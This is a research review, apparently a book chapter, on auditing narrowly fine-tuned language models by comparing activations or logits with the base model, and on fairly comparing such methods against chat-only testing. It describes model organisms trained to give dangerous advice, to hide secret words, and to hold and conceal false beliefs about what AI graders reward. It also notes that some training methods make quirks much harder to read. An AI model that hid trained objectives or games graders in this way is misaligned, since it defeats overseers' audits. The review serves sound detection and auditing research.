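The best evidence for internal comparison comes from Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give dangerous advice, and six had learned to hide a word in a guessing game. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

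Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, doesn't use a dictionary. It runs 10,000 ordinary web texts through the original and the fine-tuned model. At the middle layer, it subtracts one model's activations from the other's and averages the result for each of the first five token positions $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{ft}(x_i)-h_j^{base}(x_i)\right).$$

Averaging the differences removes whatever depends on the particular text. If the differences on three texts are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the average is (2, 0), the shift they share. The researchers then used the model itself to translate this shift into words. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the kind of training.

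They also steer the fine-tuned model with the shift while it answers unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had learned false facts about baking responded with something like the start of a cake manual.

To test whether this information is useful, they gave it to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked what the model had been fine-tuned for. Instead of this information, a second agent got the two models' ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and could ask them up to 50 more questions. Another language model, which was given the correct answer, graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5.

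| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 generally means that the agent identified the broad objective, and higher grades require specific details. With activation differences, the agent identified the objective more than twice as often and the details about 30 times as often. The second ratio is imprecise, because 1% of the 165 runs (five on each of 33 models) is only one or two runs, but the gap is clearly large.

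Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or using different graders, made no clear difference to the result. The method also worked on ten models when the researchers compared each fine-tuned chat model with its base model from before any chat training, so it could detect the effects of narrow fine-tuning even among all the changes made by chat training.

They also tested whether the shift affects the models' predictions. In three fine-tuned models, they replaced the part of the activations along the shift with the original model's values. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, much more than doing the same with randomly chosen activation differences did. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text. The shift therefore seems to be a kind of overfitting, in which the model behaves a little as if every text were about cakes.

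### A training topic is not a prediction

An agent could get a grade of 2 for a false-fact model by identifying only the subject, such as baking. For a model trained on dangerous advice, the agent had to recognise either the subject or the bad advice. These grades don't measure whether anyone could predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. For example, someone who knows only that a model's training was about investments can't tell whether it will recommend a savings account or a reckless investment.

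The activation differences alone let the agent reliably detect harmful training data or odd behaviour in three of the six dangerous-advice models. The agent can learn more by asking a few questions, but that is a behavioural test. So the activation differences mainly help the agent choose what to ask about. Chat-only agents did very well without this help on the secret-word models, because those models openly state in their replies that they are playing a guessing game.

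The signal also depends heavily on how narrow the training is. If every training document is about cakes, a constant shift towards cakes improves every prediction. To break this pattern, Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data for false facts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the signal considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

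Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy to read. Their 91% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a company's next chat model.

### The same contest with outputs only

In *Diff Mining*, some of the same researchers (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) then built a method that beats the Activation Difference Lens without using activations. It compares the two models' logits, or next-token scores. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. With about 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, this takes little computing.

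They used the benchmark and agent that Minder and colleagues had developed. Their tokens were more relevant, and their agent got better grades, at every mixture of ordinary and fine-tuning data they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary data. Much of the information Minder and colleagues had found in activations seems to have been available at the output too.

They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems reward, then trained to hide them. Two of the beliefs were that graders prefer recipes with chocolate and that they penalise a certain construction in Kotlin, a programming language. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin". In all, the tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs.

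Reading the models' answers might not have been enough to get this result. Fine-tuning can raise the score of "chocolate" in a text about football but leave the word far too unlikely for the model ever to write. Kempf and colleagues had also compared next-token probabilities, but they used only the 20 most likely tokens and found mostly differences in formatting. Diff Mining uses scores for the whole vocabulary, which a chat window doesn't show.

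Like the Activation Difference Lens, Diff Mining mostly reveals subjects. An auditor who saw the token "Kotlin" wouldn't learn from it what the model believes about Kotlin. Kocher and colleagues had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them, but an auditor wouldn't have that list and would still have to ask the right questions.

### Equal behaviour from different training

In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much such results depend on how researchers make "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known quirk. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often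 on relevant prompts.

These models showed their quirks about equally strongly but were not equally easy to read, so the readability of a quirk depends on more than how strongly a model shows it. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, 16.3% in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% in models trained with the most realistic method, which added the quirk to the data from the model's original preference training.

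This is strong evidence against inferring how strong a behaviour is from the strength of an internal signal. Two models can behave alike on the relevant prompts while the internals of one are several times as easy to read because of how it was trained. The rankings of the training methods also changed across quirks and base models, so a researcher can't apply a single correction for the training method.

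They also found that mixing in ordinary data did not consistently lower the oracle's accuracy. In eight comparisons with equal amounts of quirk-related and ordinary data, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. They had matched the strength of the behaviour, whereas in the experiments of Minder and colleagues the models sometimes learned the false facts less well when ordinary data was present. Part of the fading that Minder and colleagues saw may therefore be due to weaker learning.

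The study does contain some evidence for internal methods. A language model that read ordinary answers to unrelated prompts almost never identified the quirk, while the internal tools sometimes did. This matters when nobody knows what triggers a behaviour. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and a tester who happened to ask about dinner would soon have noticed the quirk about Italian food. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs, found little valid signal, and left them out of the main results.

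### Putting the difference into words

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tried to get full descriptions instead of lists of tokens. They used the same kind of tool that Anthropic's researchers had used to audit Claude Opus 4.6. It is trained to describe single activations, so it wasn't obvious that it could describe the difference between two. They first tested it on word arithmetic such as "king − man + woman", where the right answer is "queen". At the best position, its descriptions named the right word 80% to 87% of the time.

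They then applied it to 20 secret-word versions of each of four models, and it identified the secret word for most of them. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything. However, "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared in the descriptions of every model. When the secret word was "book", the tool appeared to succeed, but it would probably have produced the same word for any other model. An auditor could discover this only by comparing the descriptions with those of other fine-tuned models.

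Further training, which rewarded the tool for naming the right word, raised its success rate on new secrets from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma.

They also repeated the audit on three of the dangerous-advice models. The Activation Difference Lens got an average grade of 3.55, activation oracles 3.18, the new method 2.67 and an agent that could only chat 1.80. The new method's descriptions usually opened with remarks about format, such as a blog-like tone, and the agent reading them often mistook these remarks for the main finding. All three internal methods beat the chat-only agent, but the test models were again narrowly trained, and the chat-only agent could ask only five questions.

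### What a fair contest would need

To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would need test models that resemble real ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using several training methods for each behaviour, including imitation of another model and changes to the original training data, and matching how often the behaviour appears. Researchers should also include some pairs of identical models, so that a method can't score well by reporting differences everywhere.

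Contestants should predict behaviour rather than name a training topic. Before seeing the test prompts, each would write down what the two models will do differently and on which kinds of prompt. The organisers could then score these predictions with the frequency and accuracy measures that Kempf and colleagues use. They should include prompts with rare triggers and score the results on those prompts separately, because an average over everyday requests would mostly reward predictions about the use of tables and the length of responses.

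The methods compared so far have had very unequal resources. The chat-only agent that lost to the Activation Difference Lens had 20 ready-made answers from each model and 50 questions, while the Lens ran both models on 10,000 texts before its agent asked anything. The baseline of Kempf and colleagues uses 1,000 pairs of answers, and Google DeepMind ran its agent 50 times. A proper comparison would give each side equal computing time and equal help from other models. It should also include an agent with both internal and behavioural evidence, since the best agent in the study by Minder and colleagues used activation differences and then asked questions.

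None of these contests included a crosscoder. The Activation Difference Lens averages over everything that changed and doesn't list exclusive features, so its success isn't evidence that such lists predict behaviour. GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model would be a good first pair for testing whether they do. One team could work from the crosscoder's lists while another spent the same budget questioning the two models, and both could then predict the models' answers to new prompts. The test would also show whether the second team finds the difference over copyright without the lists.
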